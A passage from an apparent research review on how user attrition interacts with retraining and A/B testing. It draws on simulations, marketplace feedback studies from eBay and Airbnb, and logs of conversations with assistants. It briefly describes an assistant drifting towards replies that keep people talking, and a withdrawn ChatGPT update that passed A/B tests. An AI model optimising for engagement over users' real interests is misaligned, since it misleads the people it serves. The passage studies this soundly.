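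The guarantee depends on the assumption that some model could be correct for every user. If one exists, even a tiny weight on an old record rules out models that get it wrong. When users want incompatible things, as in the example with brief and detailed answers, the size of the weight matters. In one of Shekhtman and Dean's simulations, a record loses two thirds of its weight each round, so after five rounds it counts for 0.4% of a new one. If the company in the two-group example used this rule, a small imbalance would still grow, by about 8% per round instead of 10%.

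In this model, departure is also a good outcome when the people leaving are forgers. The opposite is true when someone leaves an assistant after a harmful answer, and their old records may be misleading as well as outdated. Training the next model on an archive that contains Ines's thanks would teach it that the answer was fine.

### Planning several rounds ahead

The methods so far choose the best model for the current round by some standard. In *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models*, Chen, Li and Zhang (2023) instead plan the whole sequence of models to keep as many people as possible in every group at the end. They point out that a company could satisfy an equal-treatment rule while all its groups shrank to nothing together.

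Their method comes from optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. The company first builds a rough model of how users join and leave. It simulates the rounds forwards to see who is left at the end, then works backwards to calculate how much each group's participation at each point affects that result. It then adjusts the planned models and repeats the process. Under the resulting plan, the company may accept more errors for the majority early on to avoid losing a minority whose data it will need later.

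In an artificial test, 60% of the larger group and 40% of the smaller group were using the system at the start, and a single mistake was very likely to drive a user away. At the end, 92% of the smaller group were using it under the planned sequence, 32% under ordinary training and 28% under DRO. The planned sequence's advantage over ordinary training almost disappeared in two tests that used real records but still simulated the departures. On a data set about people's incomes, the figures were 32%, 29% and 29%, in the same order. On one about criminal defendants, they were 27.4%, 27.1% and 18.4%, so DRO lost more of the smaller group than ordinary training did.

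Chen and colleagues note that the calculations take a lot of computing power for large models, and that judging a plan only by its end point can miss unfair treatment along the way. For an assistant with hundreds of millions of users, the bigger obstacle is probably that the company would need a roughly accurate model of who leaves and why before it could plan anything.

### How users really respond to errors

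Equations like these can show that departures and retraining could reinforce each other, and which quantities determine whether they do. Because researchers choose the retention function, the equations are not evidence that this has happened to any assistant. Researchers also mostly assume that each person reacts independently to the error they have just experienced, and that newcomers keep arriving at the same rate whatever the product's reputation.

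Some evidence suggests that retention falls as dissatisfaction rises. Besides the link at Meta between thumbs-downs and leaving, Han and colleagues found that a first-day thumbs-up rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of staying. The drop in retention is small. If half of new users would otherwise have stayed, the 7% lower odds associated with more thumbs-downs mean that about 48% stay. But the update equation applies this relationship again in every round.

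*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the largest data set, about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. It counted users as having left after 30 days without activity. Close to half of the users who mostly listened to niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly listened to popular music. This fits the idea that the recommendations served niche listeners worse, but these listeners may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they used the platform to begin with.

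Shashidhar and colleagues also built a model in which good recommendations make people visit more often and bad ones less often. The recommender adapts quickly, while users change their habits slowly. When majority and niche users are hard to tell apart, the niche users eventually stop visiting altogether if the majority's share is above a threshold, which moves as habits change. In one simulation, the majority's share was at first 50% and the threshold 53%, and both groups visited more and more often. The threshold then fell to 49%, and the niche users gradually stopped visiting. A company would not have seen the problem in its early visit figures. When the researchers fitted the model to the music data, it predicted the loss of the niche listeners, but this long-run decline was again simulated rather than observed.

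*State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, which gives access to many language models, found small upticks in some retention curves as departed users returned to a model. The basic update equation has no separate term for returning users, though Chen and colleagues allow for them in theirs. Returning users would slow the loop, provided they come back before the models have drifted too far from what they want.

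### Language models retrained on their users

Researchers have begun to apply feedback models to language models, but the closest examples each leave out part of the loop between user attrition and retraining. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives a conceptual account of the loop, in which an assistant settles on a pattern that keeps people talking, some users leave because the pattern does not suit them, and those who stay reinforce it with their feedback. The paper does not estimate the size of the effect.

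*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) gives equations for a language model that is repeatedly retrained on its users' writing. The users adapt their style to the language model instead of leaving, and each user's weight in the training data stays fixed. Under these equations, retraining alone does not make everyone write alike, as long as users are drawn towards fixed styles. If they conform to the current language model instead, retraining changes how everyone ends up writing. If users left, the weights would change too.

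*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) is about language models that learn partly from text written by earlier models. The new model learns to predict what followed each context (the text so far) in its training data. A relatively small amount of real data is enough to keep repeated training stable, as long as every relevant context remains represented.

Paid annotators might play a similar role for assistants, since they do not leave over a bad answer. In the example with brief and detailed answers, suppose the company takes a fixed share of its training data from a panel split evenly between the two tastes. Once that share exceeds about 14%, a small imbalance among the users shrinks instead of growing, although a large one can still get worse. But the company has to know which tastes the panel should represent, and the users whose feedback would have shown this may have already left.

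## Mathematical models of short tests and permanent departures

An A/B test can miss that a retrained assistant drives people away, because the test leaves out people who have already quit and people who have not yet tried the assistant. It also overrepresents long-term users relative to everyone who tries the product, since a person who stays for two years has many more chances to be in a test than a person who stays for two weeks.

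Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows that such a test can favour a version that eventually leaves the company with fewer users and lower average quality. Ma models a recommendation system, such as one on a video or shopping site. The company changes its algorithm once, rather than retraining in every round as in Hashimoto and colleagues' model, and after that only the mix of users changes.

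### Four types of user

Suppose 1,000 new users arrive every period. At the end of the period, each user either stays or leaves for good, with

chance of leaving = (1 − *q*) × (1 − *e*)

Here *q* is the quality of a person's recommendations, from 0 to 1. In practice it might be the share of recommended films that the person watches. The other term, *e*, is attachment, which the company cannot see. It covers everything else that keeps someone on the site, such as personality or job.

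The company does see one feature of each user, and quality depends on that feature. Quality is 3/4 for the well-served segment and 1/4 for the poorly served one. Attachment is also either 3/4 or 1/4, so there are four types of user. In Ma's worked example, the types are equally common among newcomers, so 250 of each arrive per period.

A well-served, attached user has a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance of leaving each period, so stays for 16 periods on average. In the steady state, 250 arrivals per period sustain 250 × 16 = 4,000 such users. Adding the other types, calculated the same way, gives a total population of 7,111, or 7.11 times one period's arrivals, the unit Ma uses.

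The company now tries a new algorithm that raises quality for the poorly served segment from 1/4 to 7/16 and lowers it for the well-served segment from 3/4 to 45/64 (about 0.70).

| Type of user | Average stay, old version | Users, old version | Average stay, new version | Users, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well served, attached | 16 periods | 4,000 | 13.5 periods | 3,368 |
| Well served, unattached | 5.3 | 1,333 | 4.5 | 1,123 |
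| Poorly served, attached | 5.3 | 1,333 | 7.1 | 1,778 |
| Poorly served, unattached | 1.8 | 444 | 2.4 | 593 |
| Everyone | 7.1 | 7,111 | 6.9 | 6,862 |

The company runs its test for one period on a random sample of current users. The well-served segment makes up half of new users but 75% of current users, because its members stay longer. The new version's average quality in the test is therefore 0.75 × 45/64 + 0.25 × 7/16, or about 0.637, compared with 0.625 for the old version. The share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. Both results favour the new version, so the company releases it to everyone.

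The population rises to 7,142 after one period and 7,152 after two, then starts to fall. It is below its original level by the seventh period and eventually settles at 6,862. Average quality drops below its old level of 0.625 in the fourth period, while the population is still above its original level, and settles at about 0.611.

### Why the result reverses

Average quality falls after the release because the well-served segment shrinks from 75% to 65% of users. Each user's recommendations stay as good as they were in the test, with a quality of 0.70 for well-served users and 0.44 for poorly served ones.

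If everyone had the new version during the test period, the company would lose 94 more well-served users than usual and keep 125 poorly served users who would otherwise have left, a net gain of 31. But a well-served, attached user who leaves would have stayed for at least another 13 periods, while a poorly served, unattached user whom the company keeps will stay for only about two more.

The two segments also adjust at different speeds. Poorly served users join and leave quickly, so most of the growth in their numbers happens early. The number of well-served, attached users falls slowly, with only half of the eventual decline complete after nine periods.

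A test on newcomers alone would correct the mix, but it would be even more misleading at first. After one period, 78.5% of newcomers remain with the new version, compared with 75% with the old one. The new version stays ahead for eight periods and falls behind in the ninth, by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The company would have to follow people for much longer than a normal test lasts to see the harm.

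The reversal requires a lopsided change. If quality for the poorly served segment rises to 7/16, the test gives the wrong answer only when quality for the well-served segment ends up between about 0.69 and 0.72. If the loss is smaller, the new version is better in the long run, and if it is larger, the test correctly rejects the new version. Ma finds that for both test results to mislead, the proportional gain for the poorly served segment must be more than nine times the proportional loss for the other. In the example, it is twelve times (75% against 6.25%). The model is therefore better evidence that a test can fail this way than that such failures are common.

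In this model, steady-state quality and steady-state population always rise or fall together. Improving quality is a sound goal, but measuring it too early causes problems. Ma also points out that a developer has to train a new model on data from the users the old model attracted and kept, who differ from those the new model will end up with. The paper leaves the size of the resulting bias to future research.

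### Correcting for heavy users

Part of the problem with short tests has a statistical remedy. Wang and colleagues propose a correction for heavy-user bias. It works because the bias in their model is roughly proportional to 1/*k*, where *k* is the length of the test in days. The procedure, a version of the statistical method called the jackknife, goes like this:

1. Estimate the effect from all *k* days.
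2. Leave out one day, along with anyone who visited only on that day, and estimate the effect again. Do this for each day in turn and average the results.
3. Multiply the full estimate by *k*, and subtract *k* − 1 times the average from step 2.

Suppose the true effect is 10 and a test lasting *k* days overestimates it by 9.8/*k*. A 14-day test then gives 10.70, and the 13-day versions give about 10.754. Apart from rounding, 14 × 10.70 − 13 × 10.754 equals the true effect of 10, because both products include the same 9.8 of bias and the subtraction removes it.

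In a simulated 14-day test with a true effect of 0.333, the correction cut the average bias from 0.022 to −0.002. When the simulation included a novelty effect (users reacting more strongly at first), the bias fell only from 0.037 to 0.013. Wang and colleagues also report that the corrected estimates were closer to long-term results on several real data sets.

However, neither the correction nor a longer test can account for people who have left. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) list this among the open problems of online testing in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, which summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They note that if a test includes nobody who was inactive at the time, the data cannot show the long-term effect on such people without further assumptions.

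### What long-running experiments found

A company can avoid much of this guesswork by running the experiment longer. In a holdout, it keeps a randomly chosen group on the old version for months or years after everyone else has switched to the new one. Holdouts are rare because they are expensive to maintain.

The music service Pandora ran one of the largest long experiments, which Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*. From June 2014 to April 2016, almost 35 million listeners heard different amounts of advertising, and the group with the most ads heard 84% more per hour than the group with the fewest. Pandora also assigned new listeners to the groups as they joined during the experiment.

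After a month, 1% more advertising appeared to reduce listening by about 0.02%. By the end of the experiment the reduction was 0.07%, so a month-long test would have understated it by a factor of about three. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening also took over a year to stabilise, but subscriptions took less than six months.

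In the final month of the first experiment, only about 41% of participants listened to Pandora. Goli and colleagues kept the others in the analysis and counted their listening as zero. About 40% of the drop in listening hours came from people who were no longer active, so an analysis of only the remaining listeners would have missed that part of the drop. The researchers warn that listeners who hate ads may leave early, which makes those who remain look more tolerant of ads.

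The short test at Pandora showed the right direction for the effect but the wrong size. At some other companies, the effect has changed direction over time. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a Facebook experiment that removed several quality checks, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube saw the opposite when it demoted "trashy" videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the comparison group's.

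Such reversals seem to be uncommon. Most participants in the 2026 workshop did not consider them a prevalent problem, and thought that they are overrepresented in published examples because they are more interesting. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions based on two weeks of Netflix data with those based on about two months. The conclusions agreed roughly 95% of the time. Relying on two weeks of data would have meant missing about a third of the versions that the longer data favoured, but never approving one that the longer data showed to be significantly worse.

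The Netflix comparison is weaker evidence about attrition than it appears from the 95% figure. Two months is short by Pandora's standards, and the two-month average includes the first two weeks, which makes the two results more likely to agree. Netflix also enrolled existing members all at once, so no newcomers joined during the tests. In Ma's example, the population was still growing after two periods, and a company that compared the first period with the second would have concluded that its short test was reliable.

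Sigerson and colleagues add that companies tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the experiments that run for a long time are a skewed sample. According to the workshop participants, reversals are more common in three areas: changes to signals of content quality, aggressive charging in games, and some pricing experiments. A new version of an assistant is probably closest to a change in content quality. The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had also done well in its A/B test. But the evidence in the workshop paper comes from feeds, search engines and shops, and the paper mentions a similar problem for chatbots only as a possibility.

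None of these experiments specifically confirms Ma's explanation. Individuals never change in Ma's model, but real people also form habits and lose trust, which could produce the same gap between short and long tests. For instance, when the search engine Bing gave some users worse results in an experiment, they first put more effort into their searches, then gradually came back less often.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google isolates the lasting effects of a change. After showing two groups different ads for months, the company gives both groups the same version. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they experienced before. Studies like this led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. But because Google measures whole groups, a remaining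 difference could mean that individual people changed or that the mix of people in the groups did.

Long tests also give unhappy users more time to leave. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists survivorship bias among the problems with such tests. Pandora's method of counting departed listeners as zeros works for hours of listening but not for satisfaction, because a person who has left does not have a satisfaction of zero.

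### Experimenting on users who may leave

An A/B test compares two existing versions, but a system can also learn during use by trying different options on each user and observing the response. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler has to choose between playing the machine that has paid best so far and trying others that might pay better. In the standard version, a bad choice wastes only one turn, but in an online service it can make the user leave permanently, and the service then loses all the data that user would have supplied.

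*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) adds the risk of permanent departure to the standard bandit problem. Users arrive one after another, and the system does not know their tastes. It recommends a category of article, such as economics or sports. If the user clicks, the system earns a point and makes another recommendation. If the user does not click, they may leave for good, in which case the system moves on to the next user.

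When all users are alike, it is best to recommend the category *a* with the highest value of

*P*ₐ / (Λₐ × (1 − *P*ₐ))

where *P*ₐ is the chance of a click and Λₐ (lambda) is the chance that someone who doesn't click leaves. The formula gives the expected number of clicks before the user departs. Suppose people click on 60% of economics articles, but half of those who don't click leave. This gives 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 3 clicks per user. If they click on only 50% of sports articles but just a fifth of non-clickers leave, sports gives 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 5. A system that looked only at click rates would choose economics.

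When there are two types of user, each click also gives some evidence of the user's type. In the paper's example, 40% of users are type X and 60% are type Y, and all users leave the first time they don't click.

| | Type X clicks | Type Y clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Category 2 | 40% | 39% |

Category 2 is the better opening choice, with a 39.4% chance of a click against 36.8% for category 1. X users are slightly more likely to click on category 2 and therefore to stay, so after six clicks in a row, the chance that the user is an X has risen from 40% to almost 44%. That is enough to make category 1 the better choice, even though no user's tastes have changed. The gain from switching is very small here, since fewer than 0.4% of users get that far.

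Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the system can learn a nearly optimal plan without knowing these percentages in advance. They measure how many fewer clicks it gets than a system that knew the percentages from the start. This total shortfall grows roughly with the square root of the number of users. With 100 times as many users, it is a little more than 10 times as large, so the shortfall per user shrinks towards zero. If a system always recommends the same category, its shortfall per user can fail to shrink.

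The proof works because only a few plans need testing. With two types and two categories, the best plan always either stays with one category or switches once. The system tries such plans on successive users and increasingly favours those that earn the most clicks. It can keep learning after individual users leave because new users come from the same population.

This result covers only two types of user, two categories, and users who always leave after their first disappointment. The paper leaves open how to learn efficiently with more categories, or when disappointed users might stay. An assistant has far more than two possible answers, and many users put up with several bad ones. In the model, a permanent departure is also visible immediately, but a company can only guess whether a user who has been silent for a week has left for good.

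### What the models leave out

In both models, departed users never return, and Ma counts anyone who comes back as a new user. If all departed users were equally likely to return, the population in Ma's example would be larger by the same proportion with either version, and the reversal would remain. The reversal could disappear if poorly served users were much more likely to return than others, because the company would then benefit more from serving them better.

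Word of mouth could matter more. In Ma's model, the number of users equals arrivals multiplied by the average stay, and word of mouth doesn't affect arrivals. If the new version attracted 3.6% more newcomers, the company would end up with as many users as before, though average quality would still be lower. If bad publicity reduced arrivals, the company would lose even more users. Departures can also cause other departures. *Matching of Users and Creators in Two-Sided Markets with Departures* (2024) models a platform where creators leave when too few people watch them, which can drive away their viewers and then more creators. This applies less directly to an assistant that people use alone.

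Neither model explicitly includes rival products. Their effect is part of the chance of leaving, which stays fixed for a given quality. But a better competitor could make people leave over answers they would once have tolerated, and an A/B test completed before the competitor launched would not show this.

The models also treat quality, or a click, as a reliable sign of how well the system served someone, so they don't account for harm that users like Ines discover only later.

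## Experiments and records from online marketplaces

Mathematical models of attrition have to assume that people leave after bad experiences and that the company hears little from them. Online marketplaces such as eBay and Airbnb can check both assumptions because they record what each customer bought, how they rated it, whether they opened a dispute, and whether they bought again. Dispute records are especially useful because they show bad experiences that don't show up in the ratings.

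### Missing complaints on eBay

An eBay buyer can rate a sale positive, neutral or negative, or leave no rating. *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (Nosko and Tadelis, 2015), which used eBay's internal records, reports that about 65% of sales receive a rating. For each seller, eBay displays the "percent positive", the share of ratings that are positive. In the paper's data, the average was 99.3% and the median was 100%, so even a seller with 98% was near the bottom tenth.

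Buyers completed more than 44 million purchases on eBay's US site in October 2011 and gave negative ratings to 0.39% of them. Yet they opened formal disputes over more than 1%, although a dispute takes much more effort than a rating. Even if everyone who left a negative rating also opened a dispute, there must have been more than 260,000 disputed sales without one. Some of those buyers may have got their money back and seen no reason to complain in public. In addition, over 3.3% of the messages that buyers sent to sellers after a sale contained language implying a bad experience. (This is a share of messages, not of sales, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two figures.)

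### Effective percent positive

Nosko and Tadelis suspected that disappointed buyers tend to say nothing, and that a seller with many unrated sales is therefore probably worse than one with few. They defined a seller's "effective percent positive" (EPP) as the number of positive ratings divided by the number of all sales, including those that nobody rated. Their example compares two sellers:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
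|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings | 99 | 99 |
| Negative ratings | 1 | 1 |
| Sales without a rating | 20 | 50 |
| All sales | 120 | 150 |
| Percent positive | 99/100 = 99% | 99/100 = 99% |
| Effective percent positive | 99/120 = 82.5% | 99/150 = 66% |

EPP counts every silent buyer as not satisfied, so it gives the lowest share of satisfied buyers that fits a seller's record. If all 20 of seller A's silent buyers were happy, the true share would be 119/120, or 99.2%. EPP is therefore more useful for ranking sellers than for estimating how many customers were satisfied. Nearly all ratings on eBay are positive, so EPP almost equals the share of buyers who left a rating. The average seller's EPP was 64%, and EPP varied far more between sellers than percent positive did.

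To check that EPP reflects quality, Nosko and Tadelis looked at whether buyers left a negative rating, opened a dispute or gave low marks on eBay's more detailed rating form. All else being equal, buyers were less likely to do any of these things when the seller had a higher EPP.

### Which buyers came back

Nosko and Tadelis then took a 10% random sample of people who opened a US eBay account in 2011 and bought something within 30 days. They followed these 935,326 buyers, who made more than 15 million purchases, until the end of May 2014. For each purchase, they calculated the seller's EPP using only earlier sales, and checked whether the buyer bought anything else on eBay in the next 180 days.

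Buyers were about four percentage points more likely to return to eBay after buying from a seller in the top quarter for EPP than from one in the bottom quarter. This estimate adjusts for price, product category, the seller's visible ratings, the buyer's experience and other factors. EPP had about half as much effect on whether buyers returned to the same seller, which suggests that they credit or blame eBay as a whole for how one seller treats them. In *Quality Externalities on Platforms*, a study of Airbnb, Coles, Jaffe and colleagues (2026) similarly note that no rating clearly corresponds to a good seller's full value to a marketplace.

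eBay did not display a seller's total number of sales, so buyers could not work out the EPP and choose sellers by it. Nosko and Tadelis therefore interpret the link as causal. However, it was much weaker when they compared different purchases by the same person. A seller's EPP being ten points higher then went with a 0.3-point higher chance of return, compared with 1.3 points in the equivalent analysis across all buyers. Some of the original link may therefore come from differences between buyers. But a comparison within one person's purchases has nothing to say about people who bought only once, and they made up 38% of the sample. Attrition gets into the analysis too.

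New buyers reacted most strongly. A ten-point difference in EPP changed the chance that the buyer came back by about 3.3 points on a third purchase, but by only 0.2 points for buyers with over 1,000 purchases. Nosko and Tadelis attribute this difference to learning. Suppose a new buyer starts out as if she had already made ten purchases, nine of them good, so she expects 90% of purchases to go well. If her next purchase goes badly, her expectation drops to 9/11, or about 82%. If she makes 40 good purchases before the bad one, her expectation rises to 49/50, or 98%, and then drops to 49/51, or about 96%.

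Learning is probably only part of the explanation, because people who disliked eBay had mostly left before they could become experienced buyers. The effect was also smaller for the first and second purchases than for the third. Nosko and Tadelis attribute this to people who came for one specific item and would not have returned anyway. In any case, the buyers whom a bad sale was most likely to drive away had made few purchases, so they had few chances to rate anything.

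### The search-ranking experiment

For about three weeks from December 14, 2011, eBay ranked sellers with a high EPP higher in search results for a random 10% of its US traffic. The analysis covers about 1.26 million people who saw the new ranking and 11.5 million who saw the usual one. It leaves out anyone who used several browsers, because they might have seen both rankings.

The average EPP of the sellers people bought from rose only slightly, from 61.6% to 62.3%. People were just as likely to buy something during the experiment, so the new ranking apparently didn't hide what they were looking for.

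In the following 180 days, 61.85% of the people who had seen the new ranking bought something on eBay, compared with 61.55% of the others. The difference is 0.3 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra returning buyers. After adjusting for past purchases and the amount of searching, it shrinks to 0.1 points, or about 1,300 buyers, which is still statistically significant. Nosko and Tadelis suggest that the group with the new ranking happened to contain slightly keener shoppers, so the smaller figure is safer. The smaller figure also agrees well with the result for the buyers who joined in 2011, relative to the change in EPP.

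The new ranking raised the return rate by 0.25 points among people with four or fewer past purchases. It had no detectable effect among those with 60 or more, but almost 88% of them came back regardless, which left less room for improvement.

This experiment is good evidence that worse service makes people leave a marketplace, but weaker evidence that the people who leave are the ones who gave no feedback. A seller's EPP reflects how many past buyers were silent, while the return rates measure whether the next buyer came back to eBay. Nosko and Tadelis don't report whether buyers who didn't rate a sale were more likely to quit eBay than buyers who did.

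In *Safety Reviews on Airbnb*, Culotta, Jin and colleagues (2023) used Airbnb and crime data from five large US cities to study something closer to real harm than a disappointing purchase. They found that guests booked less on Airbnb after a personal experience made them worry about the safety of the area around a listing. Reading other people's safety reviews had the same effect, which gives a platform some reason to make such reviews less visible.

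### Complaints in private messages

Buyers who avoid public criticism may still write to the seller. In *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine*, Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis examined the messages that eBay buyers sent after completing a purchase in June 2011. They classed a message as negative if it contained any term, such as "annoyed" or "damaged", from a standard list. Then they checked whether the buyer reported a problem to eBay by claiming that the item was missing or not as described, reversing the payment, or leaving a poor rating.

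| What the buyer sent | Approximate share of purchases | Buyers who reported a problem |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 85% | 4% |
| Only neutral messages | 7.5% | 13% |
| At least one negative message | 7.5% | Over a third |

Even a neutral message was a bad sign, probably because people have little reason to write when a purchase goes well. The word list was also crude and must have missed some complaints.

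Masterov and colleagues also scored each seller by the share of the previous year's sales that had led to a negative message. About 8% of buyers made no further purchase on eBay for a year. Buying from a seller whose score was one standard deviation worse than average raised that share by 0.8 percentage points, or about a tenth. EPP had an effect of the same size, and each measure still predicted departures when the other was held constant. The messages therefore contained information about unhappy buyers that the ratings and the number of missing ratings did not.

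The 4% in the table counts only silent buyers who reported a problem in some other way. Any who were unhappy and told nobody would be in the other 96%, so the figure doesn't show that nearly all silent buyers were satisfied.

### Estimating how unrated trades went

Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, tried to estimate how satisfied traders were when they left no feedback. They used 51,062 eBay auctions of rare coins from 2002, when buyers and sellers could still rate each other on equal terms. Buyers rated 68% of the trades, and 99% of their ratings were positive.

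Their method treats the seller's rating as a second source of information about the same trade. A simplified example with made-up numbers shows how this can work:

| | Buyer posts a positive rating | Buyer posts a negative rating | Buyer is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trades in which the seller praised the buyer | 630 | 20 | 350 |
| 1,000 trades in which the seller criticised the buyer | 280 | 120 | 600 |

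This calculation assumes that buyers either rate honestly or stay silent, and that a satisfied buyer posts a rating with probability *g* and a dissatisfied one with probability *b*, whatever the seller posted. The top row then contains 630/*g* satisfied buyers and 20/*b* dissatisfied ones, which must add up to 1,000. Likewise, 280/*g* + 120/*b* must equal 1,000. The only solution is *g* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.2. So 630/0.7 = 900 of the 1,000 buyers in the top row were satisfied, or 90%, although 97% of the ratings in that row were positive.

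The full method distinguishes three levels of satisfaction and uses the timing of the ratings to allow for one trader's rating influencing the other's. Dellarocas and Wood estimate that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. When the seller had not yet posted a rating, about 68% of satisfied buyers left one, compared with less than 3% of mildly dissatisfied buyers and about 79% of very dissatisfied buyers, though the last figure could be anywhere from 52% to 97%. The dissatisfied eBay buyers who stayed silent therefore seem to have been mostly those who were only mildly dissatisfied.

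If these estimates are right, about 62% of the buyers who left no rating were mildly dissatisfied and 37% were satisfied. But the estimates depend heavily on the model. Under the model, about 10,400 buyers were mildly dissatisfied, and only 163 of them posted a neutral rating. If many unhappy buyers posted praise to be polite, the results would be wrong. The method also needs buyers and sellers to rate each other, and in 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give negative ratings.

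Skewed ratings can still be informative. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model to eBay data. In the model, buyers are more reluctant to report bad experiences than good ones. Even so, in simulations it was possible to tell a high-quality seller from a low-quality one more than 95% of the time after only 25 sales. Bad sellers still collect more negative ratings than good ones, and the buyers in the model know about the bias and allow for it. A company that trains on ratings would likewise need to know how they are skewed. The model is also simpler than real life, with only two kinds of seller.

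### Paying guests to review

A more direct way to learn about silent customers is to pay them to leave reviews. Fradkin and Holtz (2022), in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?*, analysed an experiment that Airbnb ran from 2014 to 2016 on about 655,000 listings that had no reviews yet. Airbnb emailed a reminder to guests who had not written a review eight or nine days after leaving. For a random half of the listings, the email also offered a $25 coupon for a review.

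The coupon raised the share of guests who left a review from 24.2% to 37.1%, and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. The average fell only slightly because most of the guests who left a review after being offered the coupon would have left one anyway. Assuming the coupon didn't change those guests' reviews, the extra reviews averaged about 4.28 stars. About 49% of them gave five stars, compared with 63% of the reviews without the coupon. So the guests who left a review only because of the coupon were less happy on average, but about 85% of them still gave four or five stars.

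Nearly 63% of guests turned down Airbnb's offer of a coupon for writing a review, and Airbnb was still missing reviews of many of the worst stays. Guests who had complained to customer service were less likely than others to write a review, even when they could earn the coupon. The coupon's terms may be partly responsible, since it was valid only for another Airbnb stay costing at least $75 within a year and was nearly worthless to someone who had decided never to use Airbnb again.

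The extra reviews did not help later guests either. Listings in the coupon group earned no detectable extra revenue, and people who stayed at them afterwards spent about 1.6% fewer nights on Airbnb over the following year, which suggests that they were slightly less satisfied. This may be partly because the paid reviews were too generous. Five-star reviews from the coupon group predicted later five-star reviews slightly less well than those from the other group. Airbnb also limited any benefit by showing star ratings only after three reviews and rounding the average to the nearest half star.

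### From shoppers to users of assistants

Some eBay buyers withheld negative ratings because they feared retaliation. In the coin auctions, very dissatisfied buyers posted negative ratings at about 2.5 times the usual rate after the seller had rated them positively and could no longer retaliate. Airbnb later changed its system to reveal both sides' reviews at the same time. Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021), in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-sided Reputation Systems*, found that this change reduced retaliation and lowered ratings. Users of AI assistants don't face retaliation for a thumbs-down, so they have one less reason to withhold negative feedback.

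But retaliation cannot fully explain why eBay buyers withhold negative ratings. By 2011, sellers could no longer give buyers negative ratings, yet disputes still outnumbered buyers' negative ratings by more than two to one. Sellers could still pester buyers, and Nosko and Tadelis mention one who threatened a buyer by phone. eBay buyers also have a good reason to complain that assistant users lack, since they may get a refund. On balance, it isn't obvious whether eBay buyers or assistant users should be less likely to report a bad experience.

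A bigger difference is that a purchase usually has a clear outcome. In the coin auctions, 40% of buyers' negative comments were about items that never arrived and 35% were about the quality of items. A buyer knows about such problems once the parcel has arrived or is long overdue, and eBay encouraged people to leave ratings within 90 days. Users of assistants may discover a mistake only after the conversation, as Ines did, or never. Ratings of an assistant can therefore probably miss more harm than the marketplace studies suggest.

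A missing reaction to an assistant's reply is also much harder to interpret than a missing marketplace rating. By Dellarocas and Wood's estimates, about 15% of satisfied buyers left no rating, compared with 98% of mildly dissatisfied ones, so a mildly dissatisfied buyer was more than six times as likely to leave none. If satisfied users of an assistant react to one reply in 1,000 and dissatisfied users never react, satisfied users leave no reaction 99.9% of the time and dissatisfied users 100% of the time. A missing reaction is then almost no evidence of whether a particular reply satisfied the user.

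The reward model that Meta trained on Love reactions nevertheless resembles EPP, because the team counted every reply without a heart as a 0. With a million replies, even small differences in the rate of hearts can be detected. But these differences may arise because some people use hearts more than others, or because people use them more on some topics, rather than because the replies were better. Messages helped resolve this kind of ambiguity on eBay, and users of assistants also express frustration in the conversation itself.

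Return visits are the marketplace measure of quality least suited to AI assistants, since some people stop using an assistant because it has solved their problem. A good purchase on eBay rarely ends a buyer's need to shop, so Nosko and Tadelis could reasonably treat a higher rate of return visits as a sign of better service.

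## What conversation logs show about users who stop

Conversation logs contain more detail than sales records because they include the answer a user got and what the user wrote next. Most of the public evidence comes from two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations gathered in 2023 on a research site where people try out language models. WildChat comes from a site that gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations.

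A company first loses data when a user stops a conversation. Researchers can observe when users stop in almost any log, though stopping a conversation is not the same as attrition.

### When an assistant declines a request

The most careful study of why users stop, Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*, examined conversations with 15 models to see whether users were less likely to send another message when the model declined their first request.

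Comparing how many people write again after declined and answered requests would be misleading. Suppose 100 people send risky requests and 100 send mild ones, and the assistant declines 80 of the risky requests and 20 of the mild ones. Suppose also that 10% of the people with risky requests and 50% of those with mild ones write again, regardless of the reply. Then 18 of the 100 people whose requests were declined write again (8 + 10), compared with 42 of the 100 whose requests were answered (2 + 40). The gap is 24 percentage points, although declining had no effect on anyone.

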